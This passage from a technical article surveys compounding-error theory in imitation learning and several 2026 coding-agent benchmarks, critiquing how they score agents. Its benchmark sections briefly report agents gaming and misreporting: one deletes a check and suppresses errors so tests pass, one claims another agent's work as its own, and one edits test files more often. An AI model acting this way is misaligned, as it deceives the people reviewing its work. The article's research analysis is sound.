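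This replaces one factor of H in the classical bound with μ, which is a big improvement if the expert can always recover from a mistake within a few steps. If a mistake can ruin the rest of the run even for the expert, μ is about H and the bound is quadratic in H again.

In this result, e is the error in the states the learner itself visits, not the gold-state error. In the three-state example, if the right action in state 2 leads straight to state 1, then μ is only 1, yet the first learner still loses 3.8 points. This is because its gold-state error is 1%, but in its own runs it also errs at every step it spends in state 2.

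*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) shows that the gold-state error is enough to bound the loss if the learner visits no state more than C times as often as the expert does. The learner's error in its own states is then at most C times its gold-state error, and the loss is at most CμHe. If the learner reaches states that the expert never visits, C is infinite and only the quadratic bound remains.

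Spencer and colleagues also describe how a policy can do well on recordings by repeating the previous action. A human driver who is braking now was usually braking a moment ago, so a model that receives its previous action as input can predict the next one by copying it. This works nearly every time on recordings, where the previous action is the expert's. When the model is driving, the previous action is its own, so after braking once by mistake it keeps braking.

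### Can better learning avoid the quadratic cost?

The three-state example shows that a policy with error e can lose about eH² points, but it doesn't show that a sensible learner would end up with such a policy. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behaviour cloning learns to act perfectly on Ross and Bagnell's original example from a single demonstration.

They therefore asked how well any method could do with N demonstrations of a task with S states, if it has to learn the right action for each state separately. In the worst case, every method loses on the order of SH²/N. The fraction S/N is roughly the chance of meeting a state that no demonstration covered, so it corresponds to e. In an uncovered state, the learner knows neither what the expert would do nor where each action leads, and Rajaraman and colleagues construct tasks in which a wrong guess there causes a large loss. Even a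 learner that can question the expert during its own runs, as DAgger does, can't do better in the worst case. This is consistent with DAgger's guarantee, because μ has to be about H in tasks where a single mistake can do so much damage. If the learner knows where each action leads, the achievable loss falls to the order of SH^(3/2)/N.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) reached a much more favourable result with a different training objective. In earlier analyses, the learner minimised the number of actions it got wrong. Here it minimises the logarithmic loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's action, as language models already do in training. By the chain rule, the sum of these losses over a run is the negative logarithm of the probability of all the expert's actions in that run, so the learner fits whole runs and not just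 separate steps.

For an expert who always acts the same way in the same state, the regret is then, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

8R × log(2M/δ) / n

where R is the most reward a run can earn, M is the number of policies the learner chooses among, and n is the number of demonstrations. H doesn't appear. The proof uses the chance that learner and expert disagree anywhere in a run. This chance is the same whether the expert or the learner is in control, since the two runs are identical up to the first disagreement. A result about the expert's states therefore carries over to the learner's at no extra cost.

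The bound can still grow with H if its assumptions fail. R has to stay fixed as runs get longer, which it does for pass-or-fail tasks. If every step earns a point, R equals H and the bound grows in proportion to H. The learner also has to use one set of parameters for every step. If it learns a separate rule for each step, as in the tasks that Rajaraman and colleagues studied, log M grows with H too, and combined with R = H this makes the bound quadratic again. The expert's policy also has to be among those the learner can represent. Learning is slower when the expert's actions are partly random, and the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with H² when each step earns a point.

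In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that regret did not grow with the horizon. Spencer and colleagues had earlier found that plain behaviour cloning does very well on the standard imitation-learning benchmarks, and concluded that those benchmarks are so easy that they don't reproduce the compounding errors seen in real self-driving cars.

The horizon still matters when interpreting a gold-state score, despite the result of Foster and colleagues. Their theorem concerns how many demonstrations a learner needs. It doesn't change what can happen to a policy that already has an average error of 1%, and they confirm that the classical conversion from average error to regret can't be improved in general. Their proof controls the share of whole runs on which the policy matches the expert at every step, which is more informative than the step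 average for the reasons given in the previous section.

*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers learning from a noisy expert. At each step, the expert takes an action from some noise distribution with probability η, and the learner is meant to match what the expert would achieve without the noise. Once η is larger than about 1/H, where H is the horizon, the number of demonstrations needed can grow exponentially with H. With 5% noise, only about one 100-step demonstration in 170 contains no noisy actions. If one random action is enough to leave the usual path, the demonstrations contain very few examples of good behaviour late in a run.

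A learner that runs by itself and asks the same noisy expert for advice as it goes needs a number of runs that grows no faster than H². Sriraman and colleagues also trained models on long modular additions and school mathematics problems, and when the expert was noisy, learning from states the model reached itself clearly beat learning from recordings. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) applies the same idea to language-model agents by having a student model generate part of each run and a teacher model supply the correct action for the states that come up.

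### Continuous actions

All these results count an action as either right or wrong. That works for choosing a tool or a word, but a learner's steering angle will almost never exactly match the expert's. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner can get arbitrarily close to a smooth expert while still differing from it at practically every point. The bounds above then give no useful limit, and it is more natural to measure error by the distance between the two actions.

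Measured that way, errors can compound exponentially. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that this can happen even in systems where the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially fast, both under the expert's control and with no control at all. If the learned policy is smooth, reacts only to the current state and has no randomness that depends on the state, its loss in its own runs can be at least 1.05^H times its error on expert states, up to a ceiling and a constant factor. At 5% growth per step, a deviation of one millimetre would reach 13 centimetres after 100 steps and 17 metres after 200.

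The errors grow because of the learner's own corrections. The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert, and demonstrations that don't reveal which system the learner is in. The corrections that keep one system steady push the other further off course. A learner that did nothing would be safe in both, but would imitate either expert poorly. In a simulation of such a system, Simchowitz and colleagues found that doing nothing, or acting at random, led to larger errors at first but performed better over long runs than any of the learned policies. An evaluator who ranked these policies by error on expert states would put the do-nothing policy near the bottom.

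A learner can avoid exponential error growth if it knows how the system responds and restricts itself to policies that keep the system steady, or if the demonstrations cover enough of the surrounding states. If the system is unstable when left alone, though, no method that learns from ordinary demonstrations can avoid exponential growth. Rounding actions to a fixed set of values makes exact matches possible again, but the rounding error can also compound. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) gives a lower bound for a broad class of methods, on the order of H times the sum of the rounding error and the error from limited data.

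### Action chunking

Most robot-learning systems now use action chunking, in which the policy predicts the next several actions from one observation and carries out some or all of them before the next observation. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that long enough chunks prevent errors from compounding exponentially when the system is stable by itself. The policy can't respond to its own deviations during a chunk, so they have time to die away. Many robots meet the stability condition because a low-level controller already tracks the positions that the policy outputs.

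For systems that aren't stable on their own, Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the expert's actions while recording. This pushes the expert slightly off course, so the recordings include corrections. In a simulated running task, enough noise worked about as well as methods that repeatedly consult the expert. Zhang and colleagues describe stability as the counterpart of recoverability for continuous control.

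*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation. The paper tests "delayed" policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on what the robot saw several steps earlier. If chunking helped because it reduced the number of decisions, delay alone shouldn't help. But on 90 simulated manipulation tasks, ordinary policies succeeded 69% of the time, chunked ones 89% and delayed ones 94%.

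The theory gives chunked and delayed policies the same guarantee. For smooth, deterministic systems, a policy that reacts to the current state can lose on the order of 2^H times its error on expert states over H steps, while chunks or delays of k steps keep the factor to (k + 1)^(H/k). With H = 20 and k = 10, that is about 120 instead of about a million. Acting on older observations helps because they reflect less of the damage from the policy's own mistakes and so look more like the training data. When the robot takes position commands, errors compound much more slowly, with a factor of about H² for ordinary policies and H²/k for chunked or delayed ones.

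Delay explains only part of the benefit of chunking. On a task of hanging up a tool, ordinary policies succeeded in 28% of attempts, delayed ones in 52% and chunked ones in 75%. Choosing the delay at random at each step raised the rate to 72%, which Lazzati and colleagues attribute to an effect like averaging over several models. Part of the benefit also comes from copying people more accurately. Human demonstrators often pause before changing direction, for instance when gripping a drawer handle, and a policy based only on the current state has no information about how long the pause has lasted.

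### From step errors to end-to-end results

The comparison of imaginary runs behind DAgger's guarantee also works in the other direction, with the expert going first and the agent taking over at a later and later step. Janson uses this version to prove the quadratic bound. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same state, it gives an exact formula for the end-to-end shortfall:

shortfall = e₁c₁ + e₂c₂ + … + e_H c_H

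Here eₖ is the chance that the agent errs at step k when it starts from the gold state, and cₖ is how much that error lowers its final result on average, compared with getting the step right. In both cases the agent continues on its own after step k. For a pass-or-fail task, cₖ is the drop in the agent's chance of finishing. Gold-state tests measure every eₖ but no cₖ. If every cₖ is 1, the shortfall is eH, and if every cₖ is close to H, the shortfall approaches eH². In the three-state example, both learners have an e₁ of 0.2, but c₁ is 19 for one and 1 for the other.

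Unlike μ, this cost depends on the agent as well as the task. A small μ means that an expert could repair any mistake at little added cost, while a small cₖ means that this agent usually does. If an office's agent works only on drafts, μ is small, but the office could still get wrong ledgers if the agent never checks its figures.

The formula also holds for language-model agents, provided that the state includes the agent's history and there is a reference policy to compare with. The growth rates are harder to transfer. Most are worst cases, and a proof that errors grow as H² or 1.05^H on some task does not show how common such tasks are among software bugs or office work. The rates also apply to policies that learned by copying an expert, whereas many language-model agents have also trained on the results of their own attempts and may have practised recovering from errors. Some departures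 that the theory counts as errors may be good alternative routes, for which cₖ is zero or even negative. Estimating cₖ for real agents requires experiments in which the agents continue from their own mistakes.

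## How far do coding agents fall when they build on their own work?

Software suits such experiments because an evaluator can copy a codebase at any point, give it to an agent and test the result. Running the same chain of tasks both ways goes back at least to SciCode, a 2024 benchmark that splits scientific programming problems into subproblems. When a model reaches a later subproblem, the evaluator can show it either the reference solutions to the earlier ones or its own. In 2026, several research groups extended the comparison to agents that spend hours in a live codebase.

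Studies report large drops in coding agents' scores when the agents build on their own code instead of the reference code. Part of each drop comes from the scoring and would appear even if agents worked equally well on both.

### EvoCode-Bench

EvoCode-Bench, published by Shen and colleagues in May 2026, has 26 tasks of 5 to 15 rounds each, 227 in total. In one task, the agent builds a command-line tool for processing data files. Round 5 replaces one type of checksum with another and moves it to a different file, round 10 renames the field that holds it, and round 15 changes how the tool fingerprints rows of data. The tests after each round cover every requirement still in force, so the agent fails the round if its new feature breaks an old one.

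Each of the 13 agents has two main scores. The single-round score is the share of rounds the agent passes in one attempt, starting from the reference code. The multi-round score, MT@4, uses fail-stop scoring. The agent keeps its own codebase and conversation from round to round, and it gets credit for a round if any of four attempts reaches that round and passes it.

Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest MT@4, 54.0, compared with a single-round score of 76.7. For 12 of the 13 agents, MT@4 was 22 to 40 points lower than the single-round score. The weakest agent, Doubao 2.0, had the smallest drop of these 12, but its single-round score was only 23.8, and its MT@4 was 1.9. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best single-round score, 78.9, but came third on MT@4 with 44.0.

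The exception was Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro, which scored 7.9 on single rounds and 17.3 on MT@4. Shen and colleagues say this is largely because 60% of its multi-round failures came in round 1. That explanation is hard to follow, since failing early lowers MT@4 and not the single-round score. They also suggest that extending someone else's codebase is a different skill from maintaining one's own, which fits the numbers better. A technical fault in the single-round tests could also explain the low single-round score.

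### How much of the gap comes from fail-stop scoring?

Fail-stop scoring lowers MT@4 relative to the single-round score, and having four attempts raises it.

A rough calculation, not in the paper, shows how large these effects can be. Suppose Opus 4.7 passes every round with probability 0.767, its single-round score, regardless of whose code it is working on. By the product formula, one attempt gets through the first i rounds with probability 0.767ⁱ, and at least one of four independent attempts does so with probability 1 − (1 − 0.767ⁱ)⁴. Averaging this second probability over a task of nine rounds, close to the benchmark's mean of 8.7, gives an expected MT@4 of about 69.

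On these assumptions, scoring accounts for about 8 of the 23 points that Opus 4.7 loses, and the other 15 would be real degradation. But the result depends heavily on the independence of the four attempts. If some rounds are simply beyond the agent, all four attempts stop at the same place and the extra three are worthless. The expected score is then about 33, well below what Opus 4.7 achieved. The same calculation for the five agents with the highest MT@4 gives:

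| Agent | Single-round score | Expected MT@4 if all four attempts stop at the same round | Expected MT@4 if attempts are independent | Actual MT@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 76.7 | 33 | 69 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.4 | 30 | 64 | 52.4 |
| Opus 4.6 | 78.9 | 37 | 74 | 44.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 63.9 | 19 | 45 | 36.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 59.0 | 16 | 38 | 31.9 |

Every actual score lies between the two predictions, so the gap alone can't establish that these agents do worse on their own code.

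The calculation also assumes that every round is equally hard, that rounds succeed or fail independently, and that all tasks have nine rounds. None of these assumptions is quite true. If Opus 4.7 passed every round of half the tasks and 53.4% of rounds in the other half, its single-round score would still be 76.7, but it would average 56 even with one attempt per task. On the other hand, round 1 seems to be harder than the later ones. On average, agents passed 46.7% of first rounds in at least one of four attempts, while single attempts from the reference code passed 52% to 57% of rounds 3 to 8. A hard first round lowers fail-stop scores more than the calculation allows for, because failing it forfeits the whole task. That may be why some of the weakest agents did worse than even the lower prediction.

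The attempts were not independent in the way the higher prediction requires. In round 1, at least one attempt passed in 46.7% of agent-task pairs, and all four passed in 31.4%. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a 46.7% chance of at least one pass would mean about a 15% chance per attempt, and all four would pass in fewer than one pair in a thousand. The passes cluster partly because agents differ, but the clustering suggests that retries help much less than the higher prediction of 69 requires.

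Shen and colleagues offer two further arguments that accumulated problems in the codebase cause much of the drop. The first is that single-round scores stay level between rounds 3 and 8 while MT@4 keeps falling, reaching 15.8% at round 8. But MT@4 is a fail-stop score, so its round 8 figure counts only runs that passed all eight rounds and would fall even if the agents were no worse at round 8 than at round 3. Pass rates among the agent-task pairings still going are more informative. About 74% of those that passed round 2 also passed round 3, and 93% of those that passed round 4 also passed round 5. Both rates are higher than the single-round scores. The falling curve is therefore not evidence that building on one's own code is harmful. These pass rates don't show that it is harmless either, because the surviving pairings are the stronger agents on the easier tasks, with up to four attempts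 each.

The second argument is that agents could solve 57% of the 21,234 failed rounds in multi-round runs when they started from the reference code. That share rises from 15% at round 1 to more than 80% after round 12. But a fail-stop run ends at its first failure, and the evaluation logged only 3,657 run records, so most of the 21,234 must be rounds that no agent attempted because the run had already ended. The 57% is therefore mainly evidence that agents could have solved many of the rounds they never reached, had they started those rounds from the reference code.

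Fail-stop runs are also limited as a test of compounding error, because an agent starts a new round only if its codebase has just passed every test so far. It never builds on work that has visibly failed, so any harm from its earlier work must come from problems the tests missed, such as a clumsy design that makes the next change difficult. In 87% to 90% of the failures that Shen and colleagues labelled, the main problem was that the agent had not met a current requirement, which can happen just as easily on reference code.

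A fairer test would compare an agent's pass rate on each round when it starts from its own code with its pass rate on the same round when it starts from the reference code, counting only rounds it reached in its own codebase. Shen and colleagues describe a release of results for each attempt and round that should make this possible.

### One set of runs, scored two ways

Nukrai, Alon and colleagues (2026), in *EvoWeb*, measured the effect of fail-stop scoring directly. In their benchmark, a coding agent builds each of 32 web applications through ten plain-language requests, keeping its own codebase throughout. After every request, a second AI agent opens the application in a browser and runs a few tests, but the coding agent never learns the results. There is no gold-state condition, so the benchmark can't measure what agents lose by building on their own work. But every run continues to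 the tenth request, so researchers can apply different stopping rules to the same run afterwards.

Claude Fable 5 scored 89.7% when all ten requests counted. The same runs scored 20.8% when credit stopped after the first imperfect request. This 69-point drop is almost twice the largest gap in EvoCode-Bench. The rule is especially strict because one slightly wrong colour can end the credit and there is no best-of-four scoring.

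The scoring rule also changed the ranking. Qwen3.8 was eighth of 14 models when every request counted and second under the fail-stop rule. A different order under MT@4 is therefore weak evidence that Opus 4.6 is unusually bad at maintaining its own code. Opus 4.6 also led Opus 4.7 by only 2.2 points on single rounds, and the standard error of each score is nearly 3 points, with one attempt at each of 227 rounds.

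For their main score, Nukrai and colleagues average over hypothetical users with every degree of patience, from those who leave at the first flaw to those who never leave, so they don't have to choose a single stopping rule. Fable 5 scores 69.4%. This measure still penalises early errors much more than late ones. Over ten requests, an agent that half-completes the first and completes the rest perfectly scores 50%, while one that half-completes only the last scores 95%.

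### SWE-Milestone

*EvoClaw* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets agents continue after a failure, so damage can build up. Its benchmark, now called SWE-Milestone, contains 98 milestones from the histories of seven open-source projects, including the machine-learning library scikit-learn. A typical milestone is a new feature or an upgrade that took the original developers about 570 lines of code. In the continuous condition, the agent works through a project's milestones in one codebase, and each milestone becomes available once the agent has submitted the ones it depends on. In the isolated condition, the agent starts each milestone from the project's real code as it stood before that milestone.

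The measures need some explanation. Each milestone has two sets of tests. One set fails beforehand and should pass once the new work is done, and the other passes beforehand and should go on passing. Recall is the share of tests in the first set that the agent gets to pass. Precision compares those successes with the tests in the second set that now fail:

precision = (fixed + 1) / (fixed + broken + 1)

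A milestone's score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low.

Suppose a milestone has 17 new tests and the agent gets 15 to pass without breaking anything. Recall is 88%, precision is 100% and the score is 94%. If it also breaks 30 old tests, precision falls to 35% and the score to 50%. The average milestone has about 6,200 old tests, so breaking half a percent of them nearly halves the score. A single faulty function that many tests use could break that many.

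Deng and colleagues report that agents score above roughly 80% on isolated milestones but at most 38.0% in continuous work, where Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. The largest drop was on scikit-learn, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. No model fully completed more than 13.4% of milestones in continuous work, and most of the completed milestones came early in a project.

The two headline figures can't be fully matched model by model, because isolated results are reported for fewer models. A complete table gives the continuous results for 12 models in 15 combinations of model and agent software. The isolated results appear mostly as charts, for the Claude models, GPT 5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and, on one project, Gemini 3 Flash. The isolated scores also partly reflect how the benchmark was made. Reviewers had a strong coding agent attempt each milestone in isolation, examined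 its failures and added missing information to the instructions, until leading models typically scored 80% to 90%. They also made continuous trial runs, mainly to find missing dependencies and gaps in the instructions. The first round of these revisions moved scores by about 5 points and the second by at most 2, so the revisions can't explain a drop of more than 40 points.

### Does one regression count many times?

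SWE-Milestone has no fail-stop rule, but its scoring may count the same regression more than once. If an agent breaks 30 tests at the third milestone and never repairs them, they still fail at every later milestone. The definition of precision implies that they count as broken each time, because it refers to tests that should pass at that milestone. Deng and colleagues likewise trace failures that agents "inherit" from earlier milestones, but they don't explicitly say whether the score counts an old regression again.

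If a regression counts again at every later milestone, the effect on the agent's average score is large. For example, in a project with 12 milestones of 17 new tests each, an agent that passes all the new tests but breaks 30 old ones at the third milestone would score 55% for that milestone. Its average over the project would be 96% if that single mistake counted once, but 62% if it also counted at every later milestone.

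Counting the regression every time describes the software reasonably well, since users of each new version would run into the same bug, but it is a poor measure of how often the agent makes mistakes. The stricter measure, the share of milestones fully completed, is affected even more. One unrepaired regression fails every later milestone whose tests cover it, so this measure behaves much like fail-stop scoring.

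Recall partly avoids the problem because it doesn't include old tests. A score of 80% requires a recall of at least 67%, even with perfect precision. In continuous work, the highest recall of any agent was 56.3%, for Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code software. If its isolated score was above 80%, its recall fell by at least 10 points. Counting old regressions again can't explain that part of the drop. It can come from compounding error in the ordinary sense, where new features depend on earlier ones the agent got wrong or the code no longer compiles.

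Most of the drop, however, is in precision. With a recall of 56.3%, Opus 4.6 would have scored at most 72% if it had never broken anything, but it scored 36.3%. The 36-point gap comes from both new regressions and old ones counted again, and the two can't be separated using the published figures.

Deng and colleagues add up recall and precision over the course of each project. Total recall rises in nearly a straight line, so agents implement about the same share of new features late in a project as early on. Total precision levels off, so precision on individual milestones keeps falling. One early regression counted repeatedly would lower precision only once, and the total would keep rising in a straight line at a gentler slope. For the total to level off, broken tests have to keep accumulating faster than the agent repairs them. The finding that agents keep building features while regressions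 pile up therefore holds despite this scoring problem, though the size of the drop in the headline score may not.

The tests did not detect some of the damage. In Nushell, a command-line shell, one milestone required the compiler to reject a "break" command outside a loop. The agent removed the function that checks whether code is inside a loop and suppressed the resulting errors everywhere. All the tests passed because another part of the program happened to catch the mistake, but later work could no longer use the deleted function. A fail-stop benchmark would let this kind of silent error through. According to Deng and colleagues, SlopCodeBench, another benchmark in which agents repeatedly extend their own code, measures such decline in the code itself by tracking how the structure erodes and how much needless code accumulates.

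### Regressions and repairs

After each request, EvoWeb repeats one test from an earlier request, which gives a rough estimate of how often agents break and repair things. Across all runs, 5.2% of the repeated tests that had passed before no longer fully passed, and 21% of those that had failed before now passed. The agents made these repairs while working on something else, without being told that anything was wrong.

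These rates are close to the 5% damage and 20% repair in the earlier two-state example. The comparison is loose, since several requests may separate a test from its repetition and the figures combine strong and weak models. The AI judge agreed with human reviewers on 88% of 300 test results, so some of the apparent regressions and repairs are probably changes in its verdict on an unchanged application. Even so, the repair rate is a reason to doubt any calculation that treats every coding error as permanent.

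Eight models scored lowest on tests that combined a new feature with an earlier one. When the main score was computed separately for each kind of test, they averaged 0.51 on these tests, 0.55 on new features and 0.58 on repeated tests. Weak models often gave each page its own copy of the data, so a record added on one page never appeared on another. Each page can work in isolation, so the fault matters only when a later request connects them. Among the last three requests of each application, those that depended on more earlier features also had lower scores, as expected if errors spread along dependencies. Such requests may also be harder in themselves, and there is no way to tell without a gold-state condition.

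### Starting from flawed work

The cleanest way to remove scoring effects is to keep the task, tests and budget the same and change only the starting code. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in October in *SWE-Residual*, using tasks from two existing benchmarks, DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench. They first had three inexpensive models attempt the tasks and kept the cases in which the model declared the work complete but failed the hidden tests, which gave them 198 flawed starting points for 111 tasks. Five other agents then attempted each task twice, once from the original code and once from the flawed work. The agents received the original request and no hint of an earlier attempt.

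All five did much worse when they inherited the flawed work. The drop was 21 to 54 points on DeepSWE and 21 to 35 on Terminal-Bench. The DeepSWE results were:

| Agent | Success from the original code | Success from flawed work | Failed attempts that ended with exactly the same tests failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 72.2% | 20.0% | 76.8% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 68.9% | 15.4% | 78.9% |
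| GPT-6 Sol | 65.6% | 33.5% | 58.9% |
| Kimi K2.8 Preview | 57.8% | 13.0% | 88.2% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 51.1% | 30.6% | 72.0% |

The flawed work was usually almost right. The median DeepSWE starting point already passed 98.4% of the hidden tests, and more than half of the starting points failed only one to three. The agents could usually pass the failed tests when they started from the original code, doing so in 73% to 88% of cases. When they started from the flawed work, they passed them in 14% to 48% of cases.

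Li and colleagues call the problem acceptance bias. The agents assumed that the existing changes defined the job and rarely checked them against the request. They often opened files that the previous agent had wrongly left unedited, but didn't edit them either. In one case, Gemini 3.8 Flash read the code, ran the project's own tests, saw them pass and submitted without changing any files. In its closing message, it claimed the previous agent's work as its own. Any of the agents could have discarded the changes and started again, which would presumably have restored its usual success rate, but none did. GPT-6 Sol was the most critical of the existing work. It identified the defect and tried to fix it in 11 of 30 failed attempts that Li and colleagues examined, compared with at most 2 of 30 for each of three other agents.

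This experiment comes closer than the others to measuring how much an error harms later work, which gold-state tests leave out. In the two-state model, the success rates of agents that start from flawed work estimate the chance that an agent repairs a damaged codebase when given a whole new attempt at the task.

They probably understate that chance for errors in general. Li and colleagues selected errors that an agent had overlooked, so the obvious ones, such as a program that won't start, would mostly have been fixed before submission. The errors were also someone else's, and an agent might find its own harder to see, because it would make the same wrong assumption twice, or easier, because it remembers which parts it was unsure about. The five agents had no such memory, so their losses came entirely from the state of the code or machine they inherited.

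## Is the damage in the environment or in the agent's own history?

The agents in the SWE-Residual experiment inherited only flawed code, but an agent that continues from its own mistake has the error both in the file it will open next and in the text it rereads before every action. A full gold-state reset corrects both, so we can't tell from the improved score which correction mattered.

An evaluator can separate them by correcting only one at a time, which gives four conditions. For the invoice agent that wrote down €1,000 instead of €1,200, they look like this just before the currency conversion:

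| | Gold history ("total: €1,200") | Own history ("total: €1,000") |
|---|---|---|
| Gold environment (the saved note has €1,200) | Full gold-state reset | Environment corrected, history kept |
| Own environment (the saved note has €1,000) | History corrected, environment kept | End-to-end run |

If S(environment, history) is the success rate in each condition, the gap between a full reset and an end-to-end run splits into two parts:

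S(gold, gold) − S(own, own) = [S(gold, gold) − S(gold, own)] + [S(gold, own) − S(own, own)]

The first bracket is the loss from the agent's own history in a correct environment. The second is the additional loss from the damaged environment. An evaluator could instead use the other mixed condition, S(own, gold), but each loss would stay the same only if the two kinds of damage don't interact.

Most of the coding comparisons change both the environment and the agent's history at once. ChainSWE's second mode and SWE-Residual come closer to a mixed condition, because the agent gets an imperfect codebase and a new conversation. The new conversation contains no errors, but it isn't a gold history because it also contains no record of what the agent has done.

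### Planting errors in the history

Sinha and colleagues studied the history alone, using a task with no environment to damage. The prompt lists 100 five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn, the user gives one word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total and reports the new total. Models look up numbers and add pairs of numbers almost perfectly when each step is tested separately. But when they had to answer without writing out their reasoning, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models had less than a 50% chance of getting through turn 15 without an error.

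To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, varying the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They score only the latest update, so a planted error doesn't by itself make the next answer wrong. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which is an effect of length. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of planted errors rose, an effect they call self-conditioning.

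Greater model size reduced only the effect of length. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history, but they too got worse with more planted errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from the same ability that lets a model pick up a task from examples in its prompt. After a long series of wrong totals, another wrong total is a likely continuation.

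Thinking models, which learn through reinforcement learning to reason before they answer, did not have this problem. The accuracy of the Qwen3 thinking models at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that their training rewards correct answers instead of likely continuations. Another is that the software removes their old reasoning from the prompt, so they start afresh each turn, and their reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers. Asking Gemma3 models to reason step by step did not have the same benefit. Keeping only the most recent turns in the prompt helped, but this works only on tasks where the agent doesn't need the earlier ones.

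An agent's history also contains failed actions and error messages. *The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) tested their effect in ALFWorld, a simulated home where agents do household tasks through text commands. The model Qwen3-8B succeeded in 40.1% of runs without a failed action and 8.2% of runs with one. Hard tasks could explain much of that difference, because they cause both failed actions and failed runs. Wang and colleagues therefore paused runs a quarter or half of the way through and inserted one to three failed actions that left the home unchanged. For comparison, they inserted the same number of neutral turns, matched in length.

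Three failed actions at the halfway point lowered the success rate by 8.8 points, but the neutral turns lowered it by 5.9, so about two-thirds of the harm came from the added length. Across all the variations, the errors themselves lowered the success rate by 1.9 to 3.8 points, a real effect of history but much smaller than the 32 points in the raw comparison. However, runs that go badly can contain many more than three failures, and the experiment doesn't show how the effect grows beyond that.

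An agent's past mistakes can also be useful if the history includes the fix. *When to Intervene?* (2026) looks at agents that had already recovered from one error in a run and then made another. They recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, but 47.5% of those of a different type. This may be because agents reuse their earlier fixes, but some types of error may also be easy to fix every time.

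### Exposure bias and conversational question answering

Text-generation researchers have long called a similar problem exposure bias, where teacher forcing gives a model no practice in continuing from its own errors. Sinha and colleagues trace one remedy to Ranzato and colleagues, who proposed in 2015 to train language models with reinforcement learning so that they learn to correct earlier mistakes instead of adding to them. The results for thinking models are consistent with that idea, but removing old reasoning could also explain them.

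Conversational question answering offers an early comparison of gold and own histories. In the QuAC data set, a model answers a series of questions about a passage, and later questions often depend on earlier answers. The standard test put the correct earlier answers in the model's history. Li, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Ditch the Gold Standard*, replaced them with the model's own answers and measured the change in F1, a score for the overlap in words with the reference answer:

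| Model | Correct earlier answers | Own earlier answers | Accuracy in live conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExCorD | 67.7 | 61.2 | 87.9% |
| HAM | 65.4 | 57.2 | 87.8% |
| GraphFlow | 64.9 | 49.6 | 81.0% |
| BERT | 63.2 | 54.6 | 82.6% |

The last column comes from 1,446 conversations in which people asked questions in response to the model's actual answers. GraphFlow beat BERT when both were given correct earlier answers but lost to it in these live conversations. BERT also beat GraphFlow when each model was given its own earlier answers.

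Part of the drop came from the questions, which were taken from recorded conversations between people. Of the questions that Li, Gao and colleagues checked for ExCorD, 23% no longer made sense after ExCorD's own answers. In one conversation, a question about a band's first song was followed by "How did it fare?" The recorded answer gave the song's title, but the model had replied that it couldn't answer, so "it" referred to nothing. Automatically rewriting such questions changed the scores by less than two points, but the problem is general. If an evaluator corrects one part of a situation and leaves the rest as the model made it, the parts may no longer fit together.

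### Long sessions with a restored repository

*No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, gave agents long series of ordinary tasks without clearing their history in between. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real software issues from GitHub, an agent works through up to 40 issues from one repository in a single session. Before each issue, the evaluator restores the repository to the correct starting version and tells the agent so. The conversation and the agent's home directory carry over. This setup is close to a gold environment combined with the agent's own history, except for any files the agent has saved in its home directory.

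| Model | Average success, isolated | Average success, one session | Solved in all three runs, isolated | Solved in all three runs, one session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.0% | 50.2% | 44.0% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.8% | 53.6% | 44.5% | 36.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 50.4% | 44.3% | 41.2% | 30.5% |

Froger and colleagues also tested two sets of tasks from GAIA2, a benchmark in which agents act as personal assistants on a simulated smartphone. These sessions are end-to-end runs because the environment carries over as well as the history. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed within 3 points of their isolated averages on every set. DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 5.9 points on average over the three sets. Its loss with a restored repository was about as large as its losses on GAIA2, which suggests that history alone can cause a loss of this size. The tasks and software differ too much to subtract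 one loss from the other.

Models also became less consistent, which the average score does not show. The share of tasks that a model solved in every repeated run fell in eight of the nine combinations of model and task set, all except GPT-5.4 on GAIA2's search tasks. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.4's average hardly changed and it solved as many tasks at least once as before, but the number it solved in all runs fell. This makes sense if the agent's history matters, because each repeated session reaches a given task with a different history.

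All three models also did less work per task. On SWE-Bench Pro, they wrote 20% to 60% less text and looked at 24% to 32% fewer files. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did less mostly because they already knew the repository and needed less work. DeepSeek v4 Pro made broad changes early and edited existing test files about ten times as often as in isolated runs. On GAIA2, effort dropped as early as the second task, long before the prompt was full.

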